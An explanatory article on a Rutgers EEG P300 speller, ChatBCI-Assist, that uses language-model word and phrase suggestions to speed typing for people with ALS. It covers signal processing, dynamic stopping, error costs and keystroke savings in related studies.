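# Faster typing from scalp brain signals with a language model tuned for people with ALS

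## What was reported and how a person types with a brain-recording cap

ChatBCI-Assist is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns recorded brain activity into text without any use of muscles. Engineers at Rutgers University in New Jersey developed it for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The user wears a cap of electrodes and focuses on one key on a screen of flashing letters, words and phrases. A language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text, supplies the words and phrases. Rutgers announced the system on 20 November 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The paper (DOI 10.1109/TBME.2026.3693965) is in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*, in an issue that 张 (2026) described as new in *无需逐字拼写*, a report for China's *Science and Technology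 Daily* of 25 November. Ten volunteers averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to copy sentences exactly and 30.7 when they had to keep only the meaning, according to Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, an article in the Polish technology magazine *CHIP*. All ten were healthy, and the researchers were still planning trials with people who have ALS.

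### What ALS takes away

People with ALS gradually lose the ability to stand, walk and use their hands, and they can lose control of the muscles that produce speech, according to UC Davis's account of its own BCI research. 张 writes that many late-stage patients still think clearly and have lost only the means of expressing their thoughts. But Bublitz, Becker and colleagues (2026) report in *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* that 35 to 45% of patients develop mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and 15% eventually meet the criteria for frontotemporal dementia, which can impair decision-making capacity. Typing with a BCI requires holding a sentence in mind while concentrating on one key after another, so cognitive impairment may affect who can use such a system.

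Some people with ALS reach the incomplete locked-in state, in which they cannot move their limbs or speak but are fully conscious and can still move their eyes. To communicate more than simple signals, they depend on an eye tracker, which follows their gaze with a camera so they can pick letters or words by looking at them. Aust, Graupner and colleagues (2023), in *Impairment of oculomotor functions in patients*, compared the eye movements of 22 people in this state with those of 44 people at earlier stages of ALS and 32 healthy people. When a dot appeared on a screen, the locked-in patients were slower than either other group to move their eyes to it, both horizontally and vertically, although doctors had long assumed that ALS largely spared the eyes. The real decline is probably worse than these results suggest, because only patients who could still operate an eye tracker could take part.

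An eye tracker needs a steady gaze and accurate, repeatable eye movements. Bublitz and colleagues report that as patients lose this control, their eyes may start moving late, which slows typing, or stop short of the target, which makes the device pick the wrong key. Reflexive glances that the patient can no longer suppress also cause unintended selections. Staring at a screen reduces blinking and dries out the eyes, and some medicines make this worse. One of their patients, a woman of 64, could no longer use her device 16 months after the operation that put her on a ventilator. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* describes a younger man who began using an eye tracker in August 2016 and had to give it up a year later because he could not fix his gaze. His family then worked out a paper spelling system in which any visible eye movement meant yes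 and no movement meant no.

A cap that records from the scalp is appealing at this point because its signal doesn't depend on muscles. Łysoń rightly adds that the method still requires visual attention and that the recording is prone to interference. A person whose eye problems prevent them from using an eye tracker may therefore also have trouble with a flashing screen.

### The signal and the letter grid

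Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, that EEG is cheap and portable and follows changes in the brain quickly. But it can locate the source of a signal only to within centimetres, while an electrode inside the brain can pick up a single nerve cell. Movements of the body and eyes also contaminate the recording.

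EEG is usable for typing because one brain response, the P300, has a roughly known timing. It is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event they were waiting for. Researchers first reported it in 1965. The standard way to produce it is the "oddball" experiment, which Sellers, Arbel and Donchin illustrate with two letters in *BCIs That Use P300 Event-Related Potentials*. Once a second, an X or an O appears on a screen for a tenth of a second. The order is random, and one in five letters is an X. The person counts the Xs. The voltage rises about 350 milliseconds after each X, but not after the Os, and the rise is strongest over the back part of the head.

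The Xs would still evoke the P300 if the person counted the Os instead, because the Xs are rare and the person has to tell the two letters apart to do the task. Almost any stimulus can evoke it, including a sound or even the absence of an expected stimulus. The less frequent the target, the larger the response, as described in *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*. The delay before the response varies between 250 and 750 milliseconds and grows as the stimuli become harder to tell apart. Researchers still don't fully understand which mental processes the P300 reflects, according to *A concise overview of using the P300 component of the event-related potential*, but a typing system only needs to detect it.

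In 1988, Farwell and Donchin adapted this experiment into a keyboard. They first showed the letters of the alphabet one at a time, one per second, and asked the user to watch for the wanted letter. That letter evoked a P300, but the computer had to average several showings of every letter to find the response, so a single choice took minutes. They then arranged letters and commands in a grid of six rows and six columns and flashed a whole row or column at once, up to eight times a second. Twelve flashes could cover all 36 keys in a second and a half. The user silently counted the flashes that lit the wanted key.

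Suppose the letters run in alphabetical order, six to a row, and the user wants P, which is in the third row and fourth column. Two of the twelve flashes light up P. These are the rare events that the user is counting, so each should evoke a P300. Each of these flashes also lights up other letters, but only P is in both the row and the column, so the computer types P. ChatBCI-Assist is a system of this kind, called a P300 speller.

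Farwell and Donchin (1988), in *Talking off the top of your head*, estimated that healthy volunteers could communicate 2.3 characters a minute this way. The estimate came from later analysis of data recorded while the volunteers attended to the individual letters of a word, and nobody composed messages at that rate.

### Choosing a key and reading a mind

Łysoń writes that the system recognises a conscious choice among the options on the screen and does not read thoughts, although the headline over his article loosely calls this "writing with thoughts". 张 makes the same distinction.

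A thirsty user thinks of water while attending to the letter P, the first letter of "please". The flashes of P's row and column evoke a P300, and the computer types P. The computer extracts only a score for each row and column from the EEG. No flash corresponds to the thought of water, so the thought cannot raise a score. Its only possible effect is to distract the user. Sellers and colleagues report that the P300 shrinks when a person carries out a second task at the same time, and they count planning the message as such a task.

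With P on the screen, the language model may suggest "please", and a few selections later it may suggest a whole phrase about water. It bases these suggestions on the user's earlier choices and the context of the conversation, though an onlooker could mistake this for mind reading. It would make the same suggestions to someone who had chosen the same keys in the same context while thinking of something else. The user has to attend to a suggested phrase to select it, and can ignore it and go on spelling. This method cannot find a message in the recording unless the user has picked or spelled it.

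The computer detects a response to a flash, so "conscious choice" slightly overstates what it detects. If the user's attention drifts to a key that reads WATER, the flashes of that key may evoke a P300, and the computer may select a word the user did not mean to send. This error would involve only a key on the screen, not a private thought, and the user would have to delete the word.

Other BCIs come closer to the popular idea. Georgia Tech (2026) describes research with implanted devices in which a team detected words that people with paralysis imagined saying without trying to speak. The team also found that it could distinguish the words a person wanted to express from private thoughts. Researchers have to make that distinction when they decode imagined speech, but it hardly matters in a P300 speller, which decodes only responses to flashes.

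### Why it is slow

Gaines, a researcher quoted in Kennesaw State University's *Researcher develops brain-computer technology to help people with motor impairments communicate*, says that some systems produce only one to three words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary speech. One reason is that the signal is small. The P300 measures 10 to 20 millionths of a volt in a standard oddball experiment, but usually only 4 to 10 in a speller. Sellers and colleagues write that this is presumably because the flashes come so fast that successive responses overlap. The brain's other activity continues at the same time and is usually much larger. The response to a single flash is therefore weak evidence, so the computer has to add up the responses from several repetitions, in each of which every row and column flashes once.

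Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh (2024), in *ChatBCI*, the Rutgers forerunner of the new system, give the timing in full. Their screen had five rows and eight columns. One repetition took 13 flashes of 140 milliseconds each, followed by a pause of one second, which makes 2.82 seconds. The computer needed eight repetitions, and another two seconds passed after each selection:

8 × 2.82 s + 2 s = 24.56 s per selection

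In practice, each selection took longer, roughly 37 seconds based on the totals that Hong and colleagues report for their seven healthy volunteers. When these volunteers spelled letter by letter, about 22% of their selections were wrong, and each error required at least one more selection to delete it. They averaged just under one character a minute. One volunteer tried to write "I want to go to the restroom" but stopped after 65 selections in 40 minutes, with the sentence incomplete, because of failing concentration.

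Users also have to calibrate the system before typing, since the computer must learn what the P300 looks like in each person's EEG. In the forerunner study, every volunteer first attended to 20 keys specified to the computer in advance. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* lists this individual calibration and low speed as the remaining limits on the practical use of P300 spellers.

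Leaving errors aside, the time a message takes is the number of selections multiplied by the time per selection, so reducing either one makes typing faster. Hong and colleagues use the example "I would like to have water", which has 26 characters including spaces. At 24.56 seconds per selection, spelling it out takes 10.6 minutes. If four repetitions were enough instead of eight, each selection would take 13.28 seconds and the sentence 5.8 minutes. Hong and colleagues also show how a user could type the sentence in ten selections with suggested words on the screen, by spelling some letters and picking "would", "like", "to", "have" and "water" whole. That would take 4.1 minutes with eight repetitions per selection, or 2.2 minutes with four.

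Earlier work on P300 spellers mostly tried to speed up selections through better screen layouts, flash patterns and timing. ChatBCI-Assist combines faster selection with text prediction. It stops flashing without waiting for a fixed number of repetitions, and its language model proposes whole phrases, so a user who wants water can choose a ready-made request for it. However, fewer repetitions give the computer less evidence about which key the user wants, and a wrong key soon wastes more time than the shorter flashing saved.

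## How flashes become a choice and when the system stops flashing

The better the computer can tell flashes of the wanted key from flashes of other keys, the sooner a speller can stop flashing. Hong and colleagues documented each step of that comparison for ChatBCI-Assist's forerunner, which always ran eight repetitions.

### From the scalp to a score

The equipment took 250 readings a second from each electrode. A filter kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 30 cycles a second, removing slow voltage drifts and interference from mains electricity. The computer used 16 of the 32 recording channels, spread from the front of the head to the back. For each flash, it took the following 700 milliseconds of signal, long enough to include a late P300, which gave 175 readings per electrode. Neighbouring readings differ little, so the computer averaged them in groups of twelve, leaving 15 values per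 electrode and 240 per flash.

A linear classifier then turned the 240 values into a single score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results. A high score meant that the recording after the flash resembled those that followed attended flashes during calibration.

Each person's weights come from their own calibration. Its 20 keys, with five repetitions each, gave 1,300 flashes, of which 200 lit the right key. A stepwise procedure searched the 240 values for those that helped separate these 200 flashes from the rest. It added a value if the p-value of its contribution (the probability of a link this strong arising by chance) was below 0.1, and dropped it if the p-value later rose above 0.25. Volunteers then had to make three correct selections in a row within ten attempts or repeat the calibration, and all seven passed.

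More elaborate classifiers do not clearly do better. In *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, Chandravadia, Pendekanti and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on the same recordings from ten healthy people. With row and column flashes, the linear classifier picked the right character 98% of the time. A method based on Riemannian geometry matched it and was slightly faster, while a random forest reached 92.5% and a support vector machine 79%.

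Training the classifier on the user's own data makes a larger difference. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* simulates typing with the recorded EEG of 78 healthy people and measures performance in bits per minute, which combines speed and accuracy. When rows and columns flashed in random order, classifiers trained on the user's own data reached 51.9 bits per minute, compared with 34.0 for those trained only on other people's data.

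### Picking the row and the column

Because a single score is unreliable, the forerunner's computer kept a running total for each row and column on the screen. If s(i, r) is the score of row or column i in repetition r, the total after n repetitions is

S(i) = s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, n)

After eight repetitions, the computer selected the key where the column and the row with the highest totals crossed.

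Adding scores across repetitions helps because the P300 recurs after every attended flash, while background activity raises the score about as often as it lowers it. Over n repetitions, the gap between attended and unattended totals grows n-fold, but the noise grows only with the square root of n if it is independent from one repetition to the next. Relative to the noise, the gap is therefore about 1.7 times as large after three repetitions as after one, and about 2.8 times as large after eight, with each repetition adding less than the one before.

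This rule always selects a key, because some row and some column will have the highest total even if the user has looked away to think. The computer will then type a stray letter unless someone pauses it.

The flashes can also cause errors. Chandravadia and colleagues describe how a flash in the row or column next to the wanted key can catch the user's attention and evoke a P300, which raises the score of the wrong row or column. The user may also not register the second flash when the wanted row and column flash less than half a second apart. With the Rutgers forerunner's timing, the two flashes would be this close in about two repetitions out of five.

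Researchers have designed other flash patterns to avoid these problems. One scatters each group of flashing keys across the screen so that neighbours never light up together, but it needs more flashes. Chandravadia and colleagues compared this pattern and a third one with ordinary rows and columns. With a language model and adaptive stopping, the three patterns did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy.

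### Where the time goes

The forerunner took 24.56 seconds per selection, or about 2.4 selections a minute. Flashing took 14.56 of those seconds, with each row or column lit for 40 milliseconds and then dark for 100, and pauses took the rest. Part of the slowness therefore came from the timing of the flashes and pauses. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* simulates a speller that starts a flash every 125 milliseconds, so a repetition of 12 flashes lasts 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.82 seconds in the Rutgers design.

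Cutting repetitions saves both flashes and pauses. With three instead of eight, the Rutgers design would need

3 × 2.82 s + 2 s = 10.46 s per selection

or 5.7 selections a minute, 2.3 times as many as before. The gain in practice might be smaller. If the 12 or so extra seconds that the volunteers' selections actually took stayed the same, three repetitions would bring a selection down from about 37 seconds to 23, which is only 1.6 times as fast.

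Three repetitions would also be too few for some selections. As Ahmadi, Desain and Thielen (2024) explain in *A Bayesian dynamic stopping method for evoked response brain-computer interfacing*, the quality of the evidence varies from one selection to the next. If the number of repetitions is fixed high enough for selections with poor evidence, the system wastes time on selections that need fewer.

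### Stopping at a chosen level of confidence

Adaptive stopping, which most papers call dynamic stopping, ends the flashes as soon as the computer calculates a high enough probability that the user wants a particular key. In the usual method, which is Bayesian, the computer starts with a probability for each key and updates it after every flash.

To do this, it needs to know how scores usually turn out. The calibration data supply two bell curves, one for the scores of attended flashes and one for the scores of unattended flashes. Suppose that the user wants a particular key. If a flash lit that key, its score should follow the attended curve; if not, it should follow the unattended curve. The height of the appropriate curve at the observed score, written f(score | key), measures how well the score fits the supposition. The probability of each key is then

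P(key | scores) = P(key) × f(score 1 | key) × f(score 2 | key) × … ÷ Z

where P(key) is the starting probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the keys add up to 1. Flashing ends when the most probable key reaches a threshold, or when the repetitions reach a set maximum. In either case the computer selects the most probable key. Chandravadia and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 and a maximum of ten repetitions.

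In an invented example, a screen has four keys, with YES and NO in the top row and WATER and HELP below them. The user wants WATER, and each key starts with a probability of 0.25. Attended flashes score 1 on average and unattended flashes score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.6 is then about three times as likely after an attended flash as after an unattended one, so the computer triples the probability of each key that flashed and rescales all four probabilities to add up to 1. A score of −0.6 is about a third as likely after an attended flash as after an unattended one, so the computer divides the probability of each key that flashed by three before rescaling.

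| Flash | Keys lit | Score | Factor for these keys | Probability of WATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| 1. Bottom row | WATER, HELP | 1.6 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 2. Right column | NO, HELP | −0.2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3. Left column | YES, WATER | 1.2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4. Top row | YES, NO | −0.6 | 1/3 | 0.72 |
| 5. Left column | YES, WATER | 1.9 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 6. Bottom row | WATER, HELP | 1.6 | 3 | 0.91 |
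| 7. Right column | NO, HELP | −0.6 | 1/3 | 0.94 |
| 8. Top row | YES, NO | −0.2 | 1/2 | 0.96 |

The computer selects WATER after six flashes, in the middle of the second repetition, if the threshold is 0.9, and after all eight if it is 0.95. Flashes that do not light WATER also count, because a low score for the right-hand column makes NO and HELP less likely.

The starting probabilities can differ between keys. If a language model gave WATER 0.7 and each of the other keys 0.1, the same scores would raise WATER's probability above 0.9 after three flashes. If the user wanted HELP, WATER's higher starting probability would make HELP harder to select.

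A real speller cannot react quite that quickly. With a 700-millisecond window and a flash every 140 milliseconds, four more flashes happen before the computer can score the first.

Hong and colleagues named adaptive stopping as future work for their speller. Łysoń reports that ChatBCI-Assist includes it, but gives no formula or threshold. 张 does not say when the flashes stop. ChatBCI-Assist may use the Bayesian rule, but neither Łysoń nor 张 confirms this or reports how many repetitions a typical selection took.

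### How much faster it makes selections

The most relevant test of adaptive stopping involved people with ALS using a speller live. Mainsah, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing BCI Communication Rates With Dynamic Stopping Towards More Practical Use*, found that it raised the communication rate in bits per minute by 100 to 300% with no loss of accuracy. The participants overwhelmingly preferred it. The size of the gain depends on the fixed schedule used for comparison, since a speller that flashes for longer than necessary leaves more time to save. Even so, the result shows that the method can work with EEG from people with ALS, not only from healthy volunteers.

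Chandravadia and colleagues estimated that, under good conditions, their ten healthy participants would have made 13.5 selections a minute, or one every 4.4 seconds, using row and column flashes, adaptive stopping and a language model. They calculated this later from calibration recordings in which each person attended to only 20 characters. Accuracy was 98%, or four errors in 200 selections. The Rutgers forerunner reached 2.4 selections a minute, but adaptive stopping explains only part of the difference because the faster flashes and the language model also increased speed.

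No stopping rule can make up for a very weak signal. The simulations with 78 people's EEG all used adaptive stopping with a threshold of 0.95. Classifiers trained on other people's data failed for seven people. The simulated speller ran past its limit of 75 scans of the screen without choosing a key, and *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* counts their communication rate as zero. With a fixed number of repetitions, the speller would have chosen keys for these seven people, but many would probably have been wrong.

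### What an error costs

A wrong letter takes at least two more selections to fix, one to delete it and one to choose the right letter. One of the Rutgers volunteers needed 41 selections to copy "I would like to call my mom" letter by letter, although the sentence has 27 characters including spaces. Seven of the 14 extra selections were wrong, and the other seven match the number of deletions needed to remove them.

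The deletion can go wrong as well, because the user has to select the delete key in the same way as any other. *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems* includes this in a formula for the average time a correct selection takes. Let c be the average time per selection, p the probability that a selection is correct, and T the average time until the user has the intended result. Every attempt takes c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user then has to complete a deletion and a new selection, each of which takes T on average:

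T = c + (1 − p) × 2T

which gives

T = c ÷ (2p − 1)

At 95% accuracy, the forerunner's 24.56 seconds per selection become 27.3 seconds per correct letter. If three repetitions lowered accuracy to 80%, the 10.46 seconds per selection would become 17.4 seconds per correct letter, which is still much faster. At 70%, a correct letter would take 26.2 seconds, eliminating almost all of the advantage, and at 60% it would take 52 seconds. At 50% or below, errors would accumulate at least as fast as the user could remove them, so the user would never finish the message.

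A higher threshold makes each selection slower but more often correct, and the fastest setting overall is the one with the smallest T. That setting may allow quite a few errors, as the comparison between 95% and 80% shows. But T measures only time, not the effort of correcting mistakes or the harm a wrong message could do if someone acted on it. Ahmadi and colleagues criticize existing stopping methods on related grounds, saying that many use arbitrary thresholds or are tuned to general measures of speed that may not suit a particular use or user.

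A threshold of 0.95 does not guarantee 95% accuracy. The calculation relies on bell curves from the calibration, so it will overstate the probability of a correct choice if tiredness later shrinks the user's P300. It also treats the scores as independent, although the 700-millisecond recording windows of successive flashes overlap.

This problem has appeared in practice with a different visual speller, which uses responses to rapidly changing light patterns instead of the P300. Its designers set early stopping to achieve 95% accuracy, but *Broad-Band Visually Evoked Potentials* reports that this target was too optimistic for ten of twelve participants. When they spelled freely, four of the twelve spent most of their selections on wrong characters or deletions. The P300 simulations look far better, with a median of less than one correction per hundred characters. However, they drew their scores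 from each person's existing recordings, so they did not model users getting tired over a long text.

Errors can also cancel the benefit of suggested words. One Rutgers volunteer copied "I want some water" in 23 selections letter by letter, but needed 25 with suggestions on the screen because seven were wrong. A wrong word can do more damage than a wrong letter. In the forerunner, a chosen suggestion replaced the word the user was spelling. A user who had typed "restr" for "restroom" and then selected "result" by mistake could delete "result" in one step, but would have lost the first five letters.

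## How word prediction reduces the number of choices

English text is repetitive enough for a computer to guess how it continues. After ENGL the next letter is almost certainly A or I, and after "I would" the next word may well be "like". A speller can use these guesses to raise the starting probability of likely letters, so the user needs fewer flashes to select them. It can also show whole words as extra keys on the screen, so the user needs fewer selections.

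### Likely letters and whole words

The formula for adaptive stopping uses a starting probability for every key, which a language model can supply. In *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Mora-Cortes, Manyakov and colleagues (2014) give the example of a user who has typed WH and wants WHAT. An EEG signal that then seems to indicate T is probably misleading, because no English word begins with WHT. A language model can help prevent this error by giving T a very low starting probability and A a high one. The user still has to select all four letters.

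A key that enters a whole word, such as WHAT, saves the user from selecting the remaining letters. These keys can complete a word the user has begun or predict the next one. After "I want to b", they might offer BE or BUY as completions, and after "I would", they might predict LIKE or WANT. Completing a word takes at least two selections, one for its first letter and one for the suggestion, while a correctly predicted word takes only one. But prediction is harder because the computer does not yet have any of the word's letters.

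### From letter counts to large language models

The simplest method counts letter sequences in a large collection of text. To estimate how likely A is after the two-letter context WH, the computer divides the number of times WHA occurs by the number of times WH occurs followed by any character. Mora-Cortes and colleagues also describe a speller that used the two preceding words. After WHAT A W, its text collection contained only words that continued with A, E, H, I, O or R, so the speller treated these as the only likely letters. Counting works less well as the context grows, because most long sequences never occur in the collection, even if they make sense.

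Dictionary prediction completes words from a stored list. After the user types a few letters, the computer displays the most common words that begin with them. The basic version uses only the letters of the current word, while some versions also use the word or words before it.

*Predictive Spelling With a p300-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (2011) reports an early test in which 24 people copied the same 58-character sentence with and without prediction, correcting all their errors. With prediction, they took 12 minutes 43 seconds instead of 20 minutes 20 seconds, but got a larger share of their selections wrong. The suggestions appeared in a numbered list, so users had to find the word they wanted and then select its number. Mora-Cortes and colleagues write that this increased the mental workload. A year later, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, another team put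 the suggested words in the flashing grid itself, so users could select them like letters.

A large language model can use everything the user has typed so far, and earlier parts of the conversation if the speller supplies them. Carìa (2025) explains in *Towards Predictive Communication* that such models process a whole passage at once and weight its parts differently when predicting what comes next. Researchers tested GPT-2, an early model of this kind, and several similar models on existing collections of phrases and conversations. Longer context generally improved the predictions, but less so when the text contained many wrong letters, which is a drawback for BCI users because they make many errors. The first letter of a word was the hardest to predict.

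These models can also supply starting probabilities for single letters. Suppose the text so far is "I would like to have w", and before taking the W into account, the model gives WATER a probability of 6%, WINE 3% and WAFFLES 1%. The computer discards the words that do not begin with W, which hold the other 90%, and rescales the rest to total 100%. WATER then has 60%, WINE 30% and WAFFLES 10%. WATER and WAFFLES both continue with A, so A gets a starting probability of 70% as the next letter, and I gets 30%. The word keys can show the same words in order of probability, with WATER first.

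### The first ChatBCI

Hong and colleagues built the forerunner of ChatBCI-Assist around word keys. Its grid of five rows and eight columns held 26 letters, four function keys (space, enter, delete a letter, delete a word) and ten suggestions, five on each side. The suggestions came over the internet from GPT-3.5, a large language model made by OpenAI. After every change to the text, the program sent GPT-3.5 the text so far and a fixed instruction that specified the task, the number of suggestions and the reply format. It then split the reply into suggestions and put them on the keys. Nobody had to train a model or compile a word list for the speller.

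GPT-3.5 completed the last word if it was unfinished and predicted the next one if it was finished. When the user chose a word, the program replaced everything after the last space with that word, even if the text being replaced was a finished word, and added a space. Choosing BUY after "I want to b" produced "I want to buy". But choosing LIKE after "I would" with no space would have produced "I like", so a user who had spelled out a whole word had to select the space key before choosing a prediction for the next one. Because the program added a space after each chosen word, users could add several predicted words in a row with one selection each.

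The seven volunteers, aged 18 to 50, each chose a picture of an apple, water, a restroom or a phone and made up a sentence about it. They typed the sentence with word suggestions and then letter by letter, and were told to correct any mistakes.

| Sentence | Selections with suggestions | Selections letter by letter | Minutes with suggestions | Minutes letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to buy a new phone | 22 | 46 | 13.6 | 28.5 |
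| I would like to call my mom | 17 | 41 | 10.5 | 25.4 |
| I want some water | 25 | 23 | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| I just had water | 14 | 32 | 8.7 | 22.3 |
| I want to go to the restroom | 13 | 65 | 8.1 | 40.3 |
| An apple a day keeps doctors away | 14 | 39 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| There are some apples in the market | 12 | 60 | 7.4 | 37.9 |

On average, a sentence took 10.43 minutes with suggestions and 27.55 minutes without. The average without suggestions would have been higher if everyone had finished, but one volunteer gave up on the restroom sentence, and the one who wrote "I just had water" left two wrong characters in the letter-by-letter version.

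With suggestions, the volunteers made 27 fewer selections per sentence. Without any errors, the reduction would have been only about 14. The rest came from fewer wrong selections and corrections, as the share of wrong selections fell from 22% to 11%. Making fewer selections leaves fewer chances for error and is less tiring. However, the letter-by-letter test always came second, when the volunteers were probably more tired, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

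The ten extra keys also made each selection slower, but this comparison does not include that delay because the letter-by-letter test used the same grid with the suggestions hidden. The 30 letter and function keys alone would fit into five rows and six columns, which would save two flashes per repetition, or about 2.2 of the minimum 24.56 seconds per selection.

### Counting the selections saved

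Keystroke savings measure prediction separately from errors. They are the share of selections avoided compared with spelling the text letter by letter:

Keystroke savings = (characters in the text − selections used) ÷ characters in the text

Character counts include spaces. Hong and colleagues count only selections that extend the correct text, leaving out mistakes and corrections. Their 26-character example, "I would like to have water", takes the following ten selections, with hyphens standing for spaces.

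| Selection | Text afterwards | What the user selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Letter |
| 2 | I- | Space |
| 3 | I-W | Letter |
| 4 | I-WOULD- | Completed word |
| 5 | I-WOULD-LIKE- | Predicted word |
| 6 | I-WOULD-LIKE-TO- | Predicted word |
| 7 | I-WOULD-LIKE-TO-H | Letter |
| 8 | I-WOULD-LIKE-TO-HAVE- | Completed word |
| 9 | I-WOULD-LIKE-TO-HAVE-W | Letter |
| 10 | I-WOULD-LIKE-TO-HAVE-WATER | Completed word |

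The user in the example made 10 selections instead of 26, saving 16 ÷ 26, or 61.5%. If the speller could only complete words, each of the six words would take at least two selections, so the user could save at most (26 − 12) ÷ 26, or 53.8%. With perfect prediction, each word would take one selection, and the limit would be (26 − 6) ÷ 26, or 76.9%. The user therefore achieved four fifths of the possible savings.

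When copying sentences, the seven volunteers saved 53% on average. The maximum possible savings for their sentences averaged 52% with completion alone and 76% with prediction. The largest saving, 67%, was for "An apple a day keeps doctors away", whose later words are unusually easy to predict because the sentence closely resembles a well-known proverb.

Suggestions saved six selections (35%) for the volunteer who copied "I want some water", but the volunteer was still slower with them. The volunteer made four more errors than when spelling letter by letter, and those errors and their corrections added eight selections. The volunteer completed two words from the list, spelled the other two letter by letter, and never used a predicted word.

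### Writing what the model suggests

In a second task, Hong and colleagues asked the same volunteers to improvise a meaningful sentence beginning with H, using as many suggested words as possible. The volunteers did not have to correct errors. They averaged 8.53 characters a minute, compared with 2.76 when they copied text with suggestions, and saved 81% of selections. The average sentence had 62 characters and took 11 selections.

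This speed is partly due to the task. The volunteers did not have to convey a particular message, so they could accept whatever words the model offered, and long words were an advantage. At one selection per word, the largest possible saving in selections depends on word length. It was 76.5% for "I want some water" and 86.5% for the longest improvised text, which began "Home decor magazine subscription trends" and continued as a string of similar words, not a proper sentence. The volunteer who wrote it was the fastest, at 11.24 characters a minute.

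Hong and colleagues compare their 8.53 characters a minute with a previous best of 5.28, from the 2011 test of dictionary prediction. The participants in that test had to copy a set sentence and correct their errors, so it is fairer to compare 5.28 with the 2.76 characters a minute that ChatBCI reached when copying. The older system was faster, despite its simpler prediction software, because each selection took less time. Its users needed 21 seconds per character when spelling letter by letter, including all errors, while a single selection with ChatBCI took about 37 seconds.

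Two volunteers reached or passed the limit for prediction, which is calculated for one word per selection, because GPT-3.5 sometimes put several words on one key. One of them wrote 14 words in 13 selections, using a single key for "and the future", and achieved savings of 85.1%, above the limit of 83.9% for that text. If one key held all of "I would like to have water", a single selection would save 25 ÷ 26, or 96%. ChatBCI-Assist also proposes whole phrases, so it can achieve savings of this size when it suggests the phrase the user wants.

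### How much better the suggestions could get

*Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* compares 14 language models with a calculated upper bound. Its simulations used EEG recorded from 78 people to spell the American Declaration of Independence, which has 7,892 characters without punctuation. Up to six suggested words replaced digits in the grid. If a language model produced fewer than six usable words, an older method based on letter and word counts filled the remaining keys.

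To calculate the bounds, the researchers replaced the language model with a perfect one. For the character bound, it always gave the correct next letter a starting probability of 1. For the word bound, it gave that probability to the correct next word whenever that word was among the suggestions. The results below, in bits per minute, are for classifiers trained on each person's own EEG.

| Prediction method | Bits per minute |
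|---|---|
| None, rows and columns flashed in random order | 51.9 |
| Flashes arranged by letter probability | 54.4 |
| Character bound | 55.9 |
| Words suggested from letter and word counts | 63.6 |
| Words suggested by LLaMA 3.3 | 75.1 |
| Words suggested by GPT-2 | 75.3 |
| Word bound | 78.2 |

Suggesting whole words helped far more than predicting letters better. Even perfect letter prediction added only 4 bits per minute to the baseline, while GPT-2's word suggestions added 23. The choice of language model mattered much less, as long as the model was good at continuing a text. GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did as well as LLaMA 3.3, which has up to 70 billion. RoBERTa, which is designed to fill in missing words, reached only 59.0 bits per minute, less than the method based on counts. The study concludes that a larger language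 model would bring little further benefit and that the main obstacle is now reading the EEG.

That conclusion holds for the simulated speller, but it may not apply more broadly. The Declaration is so widely reproduced that the models may have learned its wording in training, which would make their suggestions better than they would be for a new message. The simulation also left out the models' response time. Most importantly for ChatBCI-Assist, the word bound covers suggestions of one word at a time, and offering a phrase on a single key could exceed it.

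### Using the conversation as context

A reply is easier to predict when the computer has the question. *MindChat* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a speller that gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, both the user's text and the preceding dialogue. After each selection, the screen showed five suggested words and two suggested sentences, which the user could choose with number keys.

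Each key in MindChat flickers at its own rate, between 8 and 16 times a second, and the visual areas of the brain respond at the rate of the key the user is looking at. MindChat uses this response instead of the P300. The computer identified the key from 1.5 seconds of EEG, with an average accuracy of 89% for the ten healthy participants, none of whom had used a BCI speller before.

They needed an average of 13.4 selections and 98 seconds to copy a message. Wang and colleagues estimated from each person's accuracy that spelling letter by letter would have taken 35.9 selections and 146 seconds. They also calculated how many selections an average message would take if the computer always identified the right key:

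| Type of message | Letter by letter | Dictionary prediction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, no earlier dialogue | 30.8 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| Health care, no earlier dialogue | 26.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Everyday, with earlier dialogue | 25.8 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| Health care, with earlier dialogue | 25.5 | 16.3 | 8.7 |

GPT-4o saved about 55% of selections without earlier dialogue and 64% with it. Dictionary prediction saved 36 to 43% and did no better with earlier dialogue, which it did not use. For health-care messages with earlier dialogue, a smaller version of GPT-4o needed 10.4 selections, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

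Users also used suggestions that were only partly right. One participant who had to copy "What's the best way to gain muscle?" chose the suggested sentence "What's the best way to proceed?" and deleted the last word. The participant needed 11 selections to write the full 35-character message.

MindChat reduced the number of selections by 63% but the time by only 33%, because each selection took longer. Wang and colleagues gave users three seconds to consider the suggestions, and GPT-4o took another one to two seconds to respond, so the average time per selection rose from 4.1 to 7.3 seconds. A few extra seconds would hardly matter in the first ChatBCI, where a selection took about 37 seconds. But if adaptive stopping shortened selections to the 4.4 seconds that Chandravadia and colleagues estimated for good conditions, the same delays would roughly double the time per selection.

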